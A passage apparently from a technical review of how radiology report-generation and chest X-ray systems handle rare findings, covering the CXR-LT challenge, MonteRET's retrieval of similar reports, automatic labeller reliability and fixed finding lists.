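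Developers can correct some of these errors by lowering the cut-off for a rare finding where missing it does more harm than a false alarm. A rare finding's estimated probability can stay below 50% even when the image contains evidence for it. Adjusting cut-offs is simpler for a classifier than for a captioner, because a classifier has a separate score for each finding.

CXR-LT's second task tested six findings for which the teams had no training labels, including goitre and scoliosis. The leading teams used vision-language models built for chest X-rays and described the findings in words. The best entry scored 43.2% and the third-best 22.4%. Random guessing would have scored about 17%, because every test image showed at least one of the six findings. The task comes closer to testing rare diagnoses than the CT trials do, but it doesn't test general-purpose models. Scoliosis also accounted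 for 80% of the images in the larger of its two test sets.

### Retrieving similar cases

MonteRET gives the language model the text of earlier reports as additional input. It first drafts a report from the CT scan. A classifier predicts which of the 18 findings are present in each of ten body regions, and the system retrieves training reports with the same findings. A second model ranks these reports by how well their text matches the region's image. A language model then rewrites the draft using the ten best matches, with instructions to decide by majority vote whether each finding is present.

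The next table groups the radiology findings in Lin and colleagues' study by how often they appear in the training data and averages the published scores within each group. The scores without retrieval come from the same system with only that step removed, so the comparison isolates its effect.

| Findings | Retrieval | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six most common | No | 42.3% | 16.0% | 21.6% |
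| Six most common | Yes | 51.5% | 40.2% | 42.2% |
| Six least common | No | 26.0% | 4.9% | 7.3% |
| Six least common | Yes | 37.0% | 30.9% | 30.9% |

Both groups improved, and the less common findings gained slightly more. The gap in F1 shrank from 14.3 points to 11.3.

With retrieval, false alarms rose sharply even though average precision improved. Reports generated without retrieval wrongly mentioned bronchiectasis in about 14 of the 1,401 test scans that didn't show it, compared with about 190 for reports generated with retrieval. Across all findings, false mentions per scan rose from about 0.7 to 1.7, while correct ones rose from about 0.5 to 1.3. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how long radiologists need to check each mention and how much harm missed findings would do.

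Most of the benefit came from the classifier. F1 was 25.5% without retrieval, 24.7% when the system retrieved reports from similar-looking scans, and 54.4% when it searched by the findings the classifier predicted. Two scans can look alike overall but differ in a small, important abnormality. Combining predicted findings with image-text matching raised F1 to 58.5%. MonteRET is therefore largely another form of conditioning, and it also includes reweighting because its classifier uses a class-balanced loss.

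The number of retrieved reports affects the balance between omissions and false alarms. Retrieving ten reports instead of one lowered recall from 87.7% to 65.9% and raised precision from 43.4% to 53.0%. Majority voting removes findings that appear in only a few of the retrieved reports, so it could remove a correct rare finding if the archive has few matching cases. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that conditions with few examples in the archive may remain difficult.

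Retrieval didn't improve the detection of findings at another hospital. On 82 scans from New York, recall was 8.8% for a simpler baseline and 8.7% for MonteRET, although the wording of MonteRET's reports was closer to the radiologists' own. Lin and colleagues suggest that the hospital's reporting style differed and that the archive contained no local cases.

### Automatic labellers and human readers

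Automatic labellers are also less reliable on rare findings. Delbrouck and colleagues trained one to recognise 55 labels and tested it on statements that radiologists had reviewed. Its micro F1 was 0.84, but its macro F1 was only 0.55. When it also had to decide whether each finding was present, absent or uncertain, macro F1 fell to 0.28. An apparent gain on a rare finding could therefore come partly from a change to wording that the labeller recognises more easily.

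Using the same labeller for training and testing makes this problem worse. PromptMRG's classifier learns most of its labels from CheXbert, and CheXbert also scores the finished reports. If CheXbert consistently mislabels a phrase, the system can learn the same mistake and get a better score for it.

Of these report-writing trials, only MonteRET's included human readers, and its results are reported inconsistently. Four radiology residents rated the severity of errors in 50 cases without knowing which system had written each report. According to the main text, their average ratings were 0.70 to 1.17 for MonteRET and 1.30 to 1.91 for the simpler baseline, on a scale from 0 (best) to 4. In the supplementary table, the baseline has the better ratings. Either the text or the table probably has the labels reversed, so the ratings are weak evidence for either system. They also don't separate rare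 findings from common ones.

### What depends on a fixed list of findings

SURE-Med, PromptMRG and MonteRET all need a list of findings to count, predict or search for. PromptMRG's classifier produces no prompt for a condition that isn't on the list. SURE-Med gives no extra weight to a sentence that describes only such a condition, so if $\gamma$ is 2, the sentence counts a third as much as one about a rare condition on the list.

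Researchers can extend these lists. Jin and colleagues used a language model to label their four extra kinds of abnormality, and Delbrouck and colleagues combined the answers of three GPT models to label 55. The 2024 edition of CXR-LT covered 45 diseases in 377,110 X-rays, including 19 added rare ones, according to *Overview of the CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026). But each added condition needs a labeller that can recognise it in text and enough examples to train a classifier.

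The same approach could work outside medicine where developers can list in advance what matters. For a driving system or an assistant for blind users, they could train a classifier for bollards, wheelchairs and other hazards, set each cut-off according to the harm of missing that hazard, and pass the classifier's decisions to the language model. They would need their own labelled images, because ordinary captions often omit such objects. Radiology reports are a better source of labels because radiologists try to report every important abnormality.

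General photo captioning has no such short list, so ControlCap's tagger has to cover thousands of words. Its predictions barely raised the system's score, whereas PromptMRG's prompts helped considerably, although the two measures aren't comparable. A short list also lets developers check the classifier's performance on each item and collect more examples where it fails.
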